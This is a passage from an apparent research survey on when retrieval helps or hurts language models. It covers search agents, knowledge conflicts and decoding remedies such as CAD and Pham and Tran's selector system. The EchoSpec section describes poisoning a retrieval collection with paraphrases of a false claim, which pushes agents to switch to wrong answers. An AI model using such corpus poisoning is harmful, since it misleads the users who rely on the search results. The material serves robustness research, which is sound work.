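| Wild Hallucinations, from AI texts on obscure subjects | 65 | 66 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
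| Common Claims, written by GPT-3 | 72 | 73 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| CounterFact, simple facts | 75 | 74 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Companies, simple facts | 88 | 87 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Cities, such as which country a city is in | 96 | 95 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Average | 69.1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 77.7 |

Search raised Phi-4-mini's score by 11 to 22 points on the four datasets where the model did worst alone and changed it by only a point on the others. The three one-point losses, on Cities, Companies and CounterFact, are probably too small to be meaningful. Those three datasets contain sentences built from templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". The researchers suspect that models or methods have already been exposed to some of these widely used test sets.

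Llama's average gain of 3 points from search comes entirely from AVeriTeC and X-Fact. On the other seven datasets, search lowered its score by 0.8 points on average. The X-Fact gain may partly reflect fewer refusals. Without evidence, the models refused to judge claims in languages other than English up to 58% of the time, and search results may have given them a basis for an answer.

GPT-4.1, a stronger model, averaged 84.0 without search, while the three small models averaged 76.5 to 78.2 with it. GPT-4.1 did not keep its lead on X-Fact, where it scored 62.8. A small classifier trained on Llama's internal activations, using claims from PopQA, matched the 77.7 average of Llama with search in about a twentieth of the time. Llama's activations therefore contain information about whether a claim is true that its written verdicts do not fully reflect.

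### What separates gains from losses

Evidence tends to help most when the model does badly without it. This pattern is clearest in Phi-4-mini's results and roughly holds in the cross-benchmark study. Llama's two largest gains, of about 20 points, came where it had scored close to random guessing without evidence, while both of its losses came where it had scored above 50%. The exception is AVeriTeC, where Llama 70B scored 64.0% without evidence and still gained 6.8 points with it.

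Low word overlap between claims and documents may explain why evidence hurt Llama only on ClimateCheck. In the cross-benchmark study, claims and their gold evidence shared 5% of their words on that dataset, compared with about 9% on AVeriTeC and SciFact and 12% on ClimateFEVER. A search that matches words is more likely to return off-topic text when people write claims in slang and the documents are scientific abstracts. However, the share of gold evidence that the search found doesn't predict the gains. BM25 found a larger share on SciFact than on AVeriTeC, but Llama improved noticeably only on AVeriTeC. This comparison is rough because the two datasets use different measures of search success.

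Evidence raised accuracy most when the search could reach a published verdict, as with PolitiFact's archive. It lowered accuracy on ClimateCheck, where many labels seem to be predictable from the wording of the claims. New claims usually have no published verdict and may not contain such clues in their wording, so evidence would probably help less on them than in the PolitiFact study and hurt less than on ClimateCheck.

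## Do AI agents that run their own searches avoid the problem?

AI agents that run their own searches avoid the problem only when they find the answer. An agent can search again when its first results are poor, and it scores far above its no-retrieval baseline when the answer can be found. But the same agent can score far below that baseline when the collection lacks the answer.

### How a search agent works

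In one-shot retrieval, software runs a single search and the model answers from the results. A search agent works in a loop. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then either calls a tool or answers. If it calls a tool, the software adds the output to the prompt before the next step. The model writes its own queries, chooses which pages to open and decides when to stop.

Suppose an agent has to date the Harrow Point lamp, and its first search returns only the page about the lighthouse's height. It can search again, open the engineer's log and answer 1931. But it can also stop at a snippet in the search results that gives the date as 1947. Some models, like the Gemini models in the PolitiFact test, barely search at all.

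*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) tested six open agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions that each combine several clues. Annotators marked which of the set's roughly 100,000 documents give each answer. Depending on the agent, the median number of searches per question was 14 to 33, and accuracy was 38.0% to 74.1%. On 366 questions, some agents found a document with the answer and others didn't. Agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

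The 2.2% is surprisingly low, since models of this kind can answer many more of these questions from memory. Selection may partly explain it, because an agent that can already guess the answer can search for it by name and will probably find the document. A fairer test would make the document containing the answer unavailable to all agents.

### Searching an index that lacks the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models both with search and with no tools. The models searched the BrowseComp-Plus index after every document that gives or supports an answer had been deleted, leaving irrelevant documents and distractors. The score is pass@4, which counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

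| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with search, and MiniMax M2.5 lost more than four fifths of its score. The loss in points would be smaller for a user who asks only once, because pass@4 gives credit if any of four attempts is correct. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the averages of 26.1 without search and 6.2 with it would mean about 7% and 2% per attempt.

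The researchers also found that the key information in more than half of every model's queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time (24.7% to 32.2% across four models).

Their explanation is that agents guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. If they find none, they neither return to the guess nor follow up on what they did find. The researchers call this intrinsic knowledge dependence. The explanation fits the scores, but the traces support it less than they seem to. Guessing and then checking is a sensible way to solve a puzzle with many clues, and the most accurate agent that Liu, Mao and colleagues tested often worked that way. An agent may also need more than three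 rounds to use a document. Finally, the figures on evidence use must come from runs where the evidence was available, so they can't show what happened when it was missing.

### Guessing, abstention and search limits

Some of the fall could come from differences in the prompts. The no-tools prompt instructed models to commit to their best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt, which the Kimi models did not use, instructed the model to research rigorously, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once it had collected enough information. An agent searching an index that lacked the answer could never collect enough, and if it followed the instructions and declined to answer, the grader marked it wrong.

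Search limits could have a similar effect. After 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, the software prompted the model for a final answer based on the information gathered so far. That prompt should prevent blank answers, but it directs the model to use the search results instead of its memory.

The researchers do not report how often the agents abstained or reached a limit in this test. The runs by Liu, Mao and colleagues are a rough guide, although they had a lower limit of 128 turns and an index that still held the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended without an answer in 0.7% of those runs, GLM 5.1 in 9.8% and Kimi K2.6 in 16.5%. Limits would matter more when the answer is missing, since wrong runs were about two to three times as long as right ones, but they probably explain little of DeepSeek's fall from 22.5 to 7.0. DeepSeek also answered the no-tools questions with its reasoning mode switched off,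 so its baseline may be too low and its real loss larger. Abstention could account for a good part of the fall in any of the models, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested newer models and reported the outcomes separately. They removed the answers from an index of Wikipedia and gave agents up to eight searches per question. The table shows results for 257 items from Natural Questions, as percentages. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

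| Agent | Right with the full index | Right with the answer removed | Wrong with the answer removed | Abstained with the answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.8 | 5.8 | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.5 | 4.3 | 79.0 | 15.2 |
| Search-R1 | 38.5 | 5.1 | 94.2 | 0.0 |

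The collapse in *LiveBrowseComp* is therefore not universal. Opus 5.5 lost only 12.5 points when the answer was missing from the index, because it fell back on what it had learned in training, while the small models had almost no right answers left. These questions are much easier than BrowseComp's, though, and the table has no scores without search, so it can't show whether searching made any model worse. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers to questions with no answer in the index copied words from an irrelevant passage, the same distraction that affects one-shot systems. The answers were scored automatically by matching words, which probably overstates the number of wrong answers somewhat.

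### Facts that changed after training

Agents look much better when the model's own knowledge is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts, including football transfers, new company officers and revised drug labels, that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for any of the models tested. In one kind of test, the claim check, a model judged whether a statement giving either the old or the current value was accurate.

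Walters and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six open configurations a fixed list of ten results for each fact that always included the page with the right answer. The last column of the table covers every kind of test in the study.

| Model | Claim checks right, no search (%) | Claim checks right, with search (%) | Search runs that opened no page (%) |
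|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own web search | 55.7 | 97.5 | 53.6 |
| Luna | 54.6 | 89.6 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6 | 93.8 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0 | 93.1 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1 | 92.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7 | 77.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 47.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points in every configuration. These percentages exclude abstentions, so they understate the gain. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a verdict on 194 checks without search, 104 of them correct, and on 385 with search, 361 of them correct. The conditions favoured search, however, because the models did little better than guessing without it, and so had few right answers to lose, and because the fixed list always contained the right page.

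Most of the remaining errors came from runs in which the model read only the snippets. With the fixed lists, these runs produced 87 of the 112 outdated answers, though they made up fewer than half of all runs. The rate of outdated answers was 6.4% in these runs and 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. In one case Luna, using its own search, confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had searched once, opened no pages and cited an old article on PayPal's own site.

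The gap between those rates may partly reflect which models skip reading the pages, since Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, did so most often. Luna with its own search opened no page in more than half of its runs, yet it did best on the claim checks. A more direct experiment used 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club, so the right verdict was always "inaccurate". Each cell shows how many times the model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

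| Model | No evidence | List of search results | Right page already in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

With search results, Gemma made 14 errors, all without opening a page. Qwen3 8B endorsed far more outdated claims with search results than with no evidence, although search raised its accuracy across all claim checks by 27 points. Without evidence, it may reject or decline to judge nearly every claim, which would earn a good score on outdated claims and a poor one on true claims.

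### Reading the answer layer by layer

Some models gave the old answer even with the right page in the prompt, so Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models. The logit lens converts the running total that a model has built up by an earlier layer into word scores, as if the network stopped there. They used this and a related method to follow the scores of an athlete's old and new clubs.

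Each prompt contained a short fact sheet that gave the player's old club, such as Newcastle United for Anthony Gordon. In one version the prompt also contained Gordon's current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. When Qwen3 8B answered correctly, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it failed, the new club led at first, but the old one overtook it in the last layers. The same crossover appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

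When the model answered wrongly, the page still raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's much less. Averaged over the upper third of Qwen3 8B's layers, the page lowered the old club's score by 7.4 when the model was right and by 2.4 when it was wrong. For Gemma, the figures were 21.2 and 0.5.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers recorded the scores without changing anything inside the network, unlike in the experiments that switched off copying and recall heads. There were also few failures, between 9 and 34 per model. The prompt itself stated the old club, so the page conflicted with another passage as well as with the model's memory.

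### Correcting an earlier wrong answer

A wrong answer can also come from the conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without evidence and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked again with the model's own error already in the conversation, either as its earlier reply or as a claim the user was certain of. In the main study the models could not search, and the researchers supplied passages for 709 questions.

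The first two columns of figures show how often a model repeated an error it had stated confidently in its earlier reply, as a percentage of the replies that gave a definite answer.

| Model | Error repeated, passages without the answer | Error repeated, passages with the answer | Accuracy with the answer, no earlier error | Accuracy with the answer, confident earlier error | Accuracy with the answer, user insists on the error |
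|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 65.9 | 2.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.6 | 0.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.9 | 3.0 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.1 | 27.6 | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Three of the four models almost always gave up their error once the prompt contained the answer, but Nemotron often did not. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mainly because it abstained more often. Passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer did little to correct any of the models.

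Models that run their own searches can miss the answer even when the right page is the top result. In a smaller experiment with 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first list of results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. Placing the decisive passage directly in the prompt raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 (95% interval 43 to 70) and 26 points for Nemotron (10 to 42). Even with the passage in the prompt, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds in 19 of 51 runs, and then returned no answer when asked for one. Blank replies like these could also have lowered the scores in *LiveBrowseComp*.

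The study measures how well the model recovers from errors. It can't measure the harm that search does, because it used only questions the model had just answered incorrectly without evidence.

### Copies that end the search

Agents can also miss a page they could have found when the collection repeats an error. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added paraphrases of one false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the true source in place. With eight paraphrases, agents switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had answered correctly without them. The paraphrases filled the top of the results, and the agents stopped searching early. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, went from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9.

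In tests on three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, agents that reached the true source gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time with eight copies, no more often than with one. Agents that missed it gave the false answer 70% to 85% of the time. So the copies caused errors mostly by keeping the true source out of the prompt, and one more search might have found it. The agents were small, and their results were compared with those from a clean collection, so the tests do not show whether the agents did worse than they would have without retrieval.

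### When searching protects a model

Extra searches protect an agent from this problem when the collection holds the answer and the agent reads the page that gives it. If the answer is missing, or if snippets or copied claims lead the agent to stop too soon, it fails the same way as a model that retrieves only once. Searching more does not by itself make an agent more accurate. The least accurate agent that Liu, Mao and colleagues tested searched the most, and between 77% and 94% of each agent's searches added no new evidence.

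The break-even formula roughly estimates how complete a collection has to be for search to help. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 without search and 73.0 with ordinary search tools. With the supporting documents removed, it scored 8.0. Its break-even share is therefore (44.5 − 8.0)/(73.0 − 8.0), or 56%, so search would lower its score if the collection covered fewer than 56% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a lower baseline and gained more from search, and its break-even share is between 20% and 25%. These shares are approximate because the scores come from different experiments and the low scores may include abstentions.

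Searching can hardly lower a model's score if the model could answer almost none of the questions without it. The main benchmark in *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. All the models scored under 2% without tools and averaged 28% to 43% with web search.

Some questions have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions, with up to ten searches each. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. At those rates, search reduces the total number of correct responses only if about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable.

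## Which remedies bring a system back above its no-retrieval baseline?

Few remedies beat the no-retrieval baseline with both good and bad passages. The most widely tested one, by Pham and Tran, beats it when the model already knows many of the answers but gains nothing when the model knows little. Many papers on remedies don't show whether the remedy beats this baseline, because they compare it with ordinary RAG and never run the model without passages.

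### What a remedy has to beat

A remedy that makes a model trust its passages more may raise *r*, the accuracy with good passages, but lower *w*, the accuracy with bad ones. A remedy that makes the model more sceptical may do the opposite. A fair test compares accuracy on the same questions with no passages, with ordinary RAG and with the remedy, using both good and bad passages. With good passages, the remedy should do at least as well as ordinary RAG. With bad ones, it should beat ordinary RAG and at least match the model alone. Beating the model alone is hard with bad passages because they add little to what the model knows, but matching it would be enough to reduce the break-even share to zero.

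*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) and *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) report the scores needed for this test. Pham and Tran also report them, for thirteen methods on their own benchmark, GRACE. Its questions are about facts in Wikidata, and the context is a short list of such facts instead of a passage. Each of the 675 questions comes in four versions, in which the context supports the right answer, lacks one fact needed to reach it, replaces that fact with a false one, or includes both the true and the false fact. The question stays the same, so any difference between versions comes from the context.

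The GRACE score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Without any context, Qwen3.5 35B got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong, a score of about −1, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0. A simple prompt that let the model use both the context and its own knowledge serves here as ordinary RAG. With it, Qwen scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones, while Llama scored 55.7 and −19.1. Ordinary RAG therefore matches the no-retrieval score when 47% of the contexts are right for Qwen and 26% for Llama.

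### Searching only when needed

The simplest remedy is to skip the search when the model can probably answer alone, as the popularity cut-offs used on PopQA do. Suppose a model scores 85% alone and 80% with retrieval on questions about famous subjects, and 30% alone and 60% with retrieval on questions about obscure ones. If the questions are split evenly, always searching scores 70%, never searching scores 57.5%, and searching only for obscure subjects scores 72.5%. Selective search beats both baselines, but its gain over always searching can't exceed the accuracy that retrieval loses on famous subjects, which is 2.5 points overall in this example.

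A rule of this kind uses only the question. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE*, a companion paper with a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, that a search on the same question can return good evidence, false evidence or none. A rule applied before the search can't distinguish these cases.

*Self-RAG* (Asai et al., 2023) trains the model to write special markers as it answers. One marker requests a search, and others record whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the sentence the model has just written.

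A system can also search every time and then decide whether to use the result. The confidence rule from *ClashEval* does this by keeping either the model's own answer or the passage's, depending on how sure the model is of each. Pham and Tran tested it on 10,942 *ClashEval* items, 89% of which had an altered document. With Llama, the rule scored −55.9, below both ordinary RAG (−40.2) and the model alone (−38.3). With Qwen, it scored −47.7, better than ordinary RAG (−53.9) but worse than the model alone (−43.0). Self-Route uses the model's memory only when the context doesn't contain an answer, so it gives no protection against false facts in the context. On GRACE's wrong contexts, it scored −60.7 with Qwen and −57.8 with Llama.

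### Filtering and replacing passages

Corrective RAG (Yan et al., 2024) uses a small evaluator model to score how well the retrieved passages fit the question before the main model reads them. If the score is high, the system cuts the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones and joins the rest. If the score is low, it discards the passages and searches the web. For scores in between, it uses both the filtered passages and web results. This helps most when the original collection lacks the answer and the web has it. It did not help Llama 2 on RAGuard, where accuracy fell by 13 points.

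*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran et al., 2023) tests a filter that ignores a retrieved passage unless a separate model judges that it implies the proposed answer to the question. The filter largely stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded useful passages.

Pham and Tran ran into a similar problem when they had a model check each fact in the context and deleted the facts it rejected. Given one true and one false fact, the model rated the true one higher 87.5% of the time. But deleting the rejected facts worked no better than deleting facts at random, because it removed the relation the model needed to follow the question, and the model then abstained. Marking each fact with the model's degree of belief lowered the score by 1 to 4 points, since a low mark could mean either that the fact was false or that the model had never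 come across it.

Filters that compare a passage with the question or the answer can also miss false passages. A page that wrongly dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1947 is relevant and fully supports the answer 1947, so Self-RAG's markers, Corrective RAG's evaluator and Yoran's filter could all let it through. These methods are better suited to removing distractors.

### Training on noisy passages

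Because their filter discarded good passages, Yoran and colleagues then trained the model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones. About 1,000 examples were enough to make it robust to irrelevant passages while keeping its accuracy with relevant ones. Together with the Llama 3.1 and AliceAI training experiments described earlier, this result suggests that a model can learn, with fairly little training, to rely on its own knowledge when a passage doesn't help.

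False passages are a harder case, because the model must learn to follow some confident statements and reject others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, argue that training on all kinds of passage at once sends contradictory signals. They train three specialist copies of one model, on reliable, mixed and false passages respectively. A fourth copy then writes its own answers during training, and the specialist that matches each example corrects it word by word. Each specialist beat a jointly trained model on its own kind of passage, and the final model beat the other remedies in their tests. These comparisons don't show whether the final model does better than the model without retrieval.

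Training can also make a model worse at handling wrong contexts without improving its use of right ones. TCR, a 2026 method that trains a model to handle conflicts, scored 56.7 on GRACE's right contexts with Llama, about the same as ordinary RAG. On wrong contexts it scored −41.5, 22 points worse than ordinary RAG.

### Amplifying the passage

Context-aware decoding (CAD) changes how the model picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that ignore new information. Their example is a model that still gives two as the number of football World Cups Argentina has won after reading a document that lists three. The method runs the model twice, with and without the passage, and gives each possible next word the score

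(1 + α) × (score with the passage) − α × (score without it)

At α = 0 this is ordinary RAG, and a higher α favours words that the passage made more likely. With α = 1, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the passage's answer to 37.7% of questions whose passages contained a swapped name, up from 9.6%. The researchers counted this as an improvement because they wanted the model to follow the passage. They did not report scores without passages.

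A small example shows why the method fails when the passage is wrong. Suppose the model scores 1931 two points above 1947 without a passage, but puts 1947 half a point ahead after reading the mistaken page. If these are the only candidates, ordinary RAG gives 1947 a probability of 62%. With α = 1, the lead grows to 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3 points and the probability to 95%. The formula subtracts the model's original preference for 1931, so for the same half-point lead, a stronger original preference would make the model even surer of 1947.

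Jiang and colleagues write this whole family of methods as one formula,

(1 − τ) × (score without the passage) + τ × (score with it)

where τ = 0 ignores the passage, τ = 1 is ordinary RAG and τ = 2 is CAD with α = 1. In the example, 1931 wins whenever τ is below 0.8. But if the model had believed 1947 and the passage had correctly given 1931, the same arithmetic would require τ to be above 0.8. When they varied τ on Llama 3 8B, raising it from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of right answers from 2% to 71% on questions where only the passage was right. On questions where only the model was right, the share fell from 92% to 18%. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) starts from the other end, with the *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) method adding a weighted share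 of the passage's influence to the model's own scores, but any fixed weight faces the same trade-off.

AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. This is meant to amplify the passage's influence only when it adds something new. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD on the 267 GRACE questions that Llama answered correctly without context, giving the model the wrong context each time. The no-retrieval baseline on these questions is therefore 100%.

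| Outcome with the wrong context | Ordinary RAG | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (%) | 19.9 | 47.9 | 69.7 |
| Abstained (%) | 68.2 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| Right answer (%) | 12.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Amplification mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. On the same questions with the right context, AdaCAD was correct 92.8% of the time and ordinary RAG 81.1%, so the method works as intended when the context is reliable.

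Jiang and colleagues tried to make τ move in both directions. At each word, their method compares how sure the model is of its top choice with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model surer, the method increases the passage's influence. Otherwise, it moves back towards the model's own scores. On questions where the model was right and the passage wrong, four open models scored between 1% and 5% with ordinary RAG and between 16% and 33% with the new method. They also ran some of these models without any passage, and those scored 72% to 92%, so the method still falls far short of the no-retrieval baseline.

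### Writing down the model's own answer first

Telling a model that it may use its own knowledge is often not enough. On the GRACE questions that each model could answer without retrieval, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0% when ordinary RAG gave them a wrong context, even though they were told that neither the context nor their own knowledge was automatically authoritative. Qwen mostly copied the false fact, and Llama mostly abstained.

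Astute RAG first has the model write a short passage from memory, or nothing if it doesn't know. The model then compares this passage with the retrieved ones, keeping track of each one's source, groups the statements that agree, and answers from the group that seems most reliable. A related method, GenRead, replaces the retrieved passages with ones the model writes itself.

On GRACE, Astute RAG lost much less than ordinary RAG on wrong contexts, scoring −8.4 with Qwen and −8.9 with Llama. But it also gave up much of the benefit of right contexts, scoring 40.1 and 21.5. Its break-even share with Qwen was 15%, against 47% for ordinary RAG. With Llama, it gave up so much of the benefit of right contexts that its break-even share was 30%, slightly worse than ordinary RAG's 26%. Whether Astute RAG is an improvement depends on the model as well as the collection.

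### Abstaining when unsure

Abstention can't raise plain accuracy, but it can lift a system above its baseline when wrong answers are penalized. GRACE deducts one point for a wrong answer, so by the rule given earlier a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Pham and Tran's system scored 3.0 to 5.9 points higher on GRACE with this rule than when it always answered, and up to 34.6 points higher on *ClashEval*. Every method they ran on *ClashEval* had a negative total, so refusing every question would have beaten them all with a score of zero.

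Deciding when to abstain is harder. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency rater can flag passages that lack the answer, but a model can often answer correctly anyway. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to estimate whether the supplied facts, taken together, support an answer, and made the system choose "insufficient information" when the estimate was low. The system also told the model which facts were relevant. Used alone, this guidance helped when the answer was there but lowered accuracy when one necessary fact was missing, since the remaining facts still looked relevant. With the abstention step, accuracy on questions with a missing fact rose from 55.4% to 67.9%, but the system abstained too often when the context contained similar-looking distractors. The test counts following a false fact as correct, so it doesn't measure whether the system can resist false facts.

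Abstention is also a weak defence against false passages. With its error rate held to 5% on *ClashEval*, Pham and Tran's system with Qwen could answer 93% of the questions when no documents were altered, but only 16% of the questions when 10% of the documents were altered.

### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

Pham and Tran argue that these trade-offs are unavoidable for any method that ignores π, the share of contexts that are right. As in the accuracy formula behind the break-even share, such a method's score is a weighted average of its scores on right and wrong contexts, so it changes linearly with π. The argument assumes that collections differ only in π, so that right contexts look the same in every collection, and so do wrong ones.

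Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, and let π be the fraction of contexts that are right. A rule that always repeats the context scores 2π − 1 on average. A rule that always gives the model's own answer, which is right 60% of the time, scores 0.2 whatever π is. The second rule does better when π is below 60%, and the first does better when it is above. Someone who knew π could switch rules at 60%, and their score would be flat up to that point and rise after it. In general, the best attainable score at each π is the highest of the lines for all the available rules. These highest points form a convex curve, which can bend upwards but never downwards. A fixed rule matches this curve only where no other rule does better.

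AdaCAD adjusts to the size of the disagreement between the model and the retrieved context, but this doesn't solve the problem because the size doesn't indicate which is right. Suppose the correct year is 1931. The model might believe 1931 and read a page that gives 1947, or believe 1947 and read a page that gives 1931. If the two sets of predictions simply trade places, the divergence between them is the same in both cases, so it gives no evidence about whether the page or the model is right.

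GRACE supports this. On wrong contexts, AdaCAD's weight at the first word of the answer averaged 0.375 when Llama knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, which is well within the margin of error. The weight was somewhat higher for a wrong context than for the right context of the same question, so it is a weak sign that the context is wrong. But when Pham and Tran split the wrong contexts into thirds by weight, AdaCAD's score fell as the weight rose, from −38.2 to −67.1 to −79.1. That trend disappeared when they averaged the weight over every word of the output, so it depends on the first word, where the model usually commits to a name.

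The proof covers only symmetric measures, which give the same value when the two sources are swapped. A signal about one source alone, such as how confident the model is in its own answer, can still help.

### A system that takes the share as an input

Pham and Tran therefore built a system that estimates how reliable the model's own knowledge is and lets the operator specify π. The model first reads the question and the context and writes short notes from memory, such as a fact that contradicts the context. It does this six times, on the theory that learned facts will recur and guesses will vary. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe". The model then reads the unedited context with the notes and states separately what each source supports. When the question was what award John Steinbeck received and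 the context named the Alabama Hall of Fame, the model reported that answer and added that, as far as it knew, he had won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

A final component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It then adjusts the candidates that came from the context by multiplying their odds by

[π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share of right contexts in its training data, 25%. If the selector gives a context's answer a 50% chance and the operator sets π to 75%, the odds rise ninefold and the chance becomes 90%. If the operator sets π to 10%, the chance falls to 25%. The system gives the best candidate if its chance is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

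The table gives GRACE scores with π set to 25%, and the break-even shares that follow from them.

| Model | Method | Right context | Wrong context | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No context | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| | Ordinary RAG | 55.7 | −19.1 | 26% |
| | CAD | 60.3 | −45.5 | 43% |
| | AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | 48% |
| | Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 | 30% |
| | Pham and Tran's system | 57.6 | −4.1 | 7% |
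| Qwen3.5 35B | No context | −1.2 | −1.2 | |
| | Ordinary RAG | 70.5 | −63.9 | 47% |
| | Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 15% |
| | Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 | 0% |

With π fixed at 25%, neither model quite passes the test. Qwen scores 6 points below ordinary RAG when the context is right, and Llama scores 4 points below its no-retrieval baseline when the context is wrong. The system does better when π matches the true share of right contexts. When 10% of contexts are right, it scores about 24 with Qwen and 5 with Llama, compared with about 0 for each model alone and −50 and −12 for ordinary RAG. At that share, it beats the best other method by 26 points with Qwen and 11 with Llama. It is not significantly worse than the best other method at any share.

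Most of the gain comes from the notes. When the context was wrong but the models could answer the question without it, the notes raised the share of right answers from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. Removing the notes lowered the overall share of right answers by 21.7 points for Qwen and 14.4 points for Llama.

However, the comparison with the no-retrieval baseline somewhat favors the system, which has a trained selector that determines when it abstains. Without retrieval or a selector, Qwen answered 88% of the questions and got half of those wrong. A model without context but with the same kind of selector might also score well above zero.

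### Where the system stops helping

Because Pham and Tran had developed the system on GRACE, they fixed its design and then tested it once on *ClashEval*. With Qwen, the system did almost as well as ordinary RAG on unaltered documents (83.2 against 84.6) and beat both ordinary RAG and the model alone on altered ones (−36.1 against −71.7 and −42.8). With Llama, it only tied with the model alone on altered documents and scored 30 points below ordinary RAG on unaltered ones. The researchers attribute that loss to a formatting fault that cut off Llama's list-style answers before they reached the selector.

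On Mintaka, a set of questions that involve comparing, counting or combining facts, an earlier version scored 21.8 with Qwen, while GenRead scored 45.4. Its selector had learned from simpler questions to pick names out of the notes, and it answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. The current version no longer offers such names as candidates, but its selector still needs training on questions and contexts like those it will be used on.

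The system also can't help a model that lacks the knowledge. Qwen alone was wrong on 60.5% of 1,000 questions about housing law. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for ordinary RAG, and raising π to 99% brought the system's score to only 8.8. Outdated knowledge causes a similar problem. On questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, the system with Qwen scored 16 points below ordinary RAG when the context was right, because it sometimes chose the model's remembered answer over the context.

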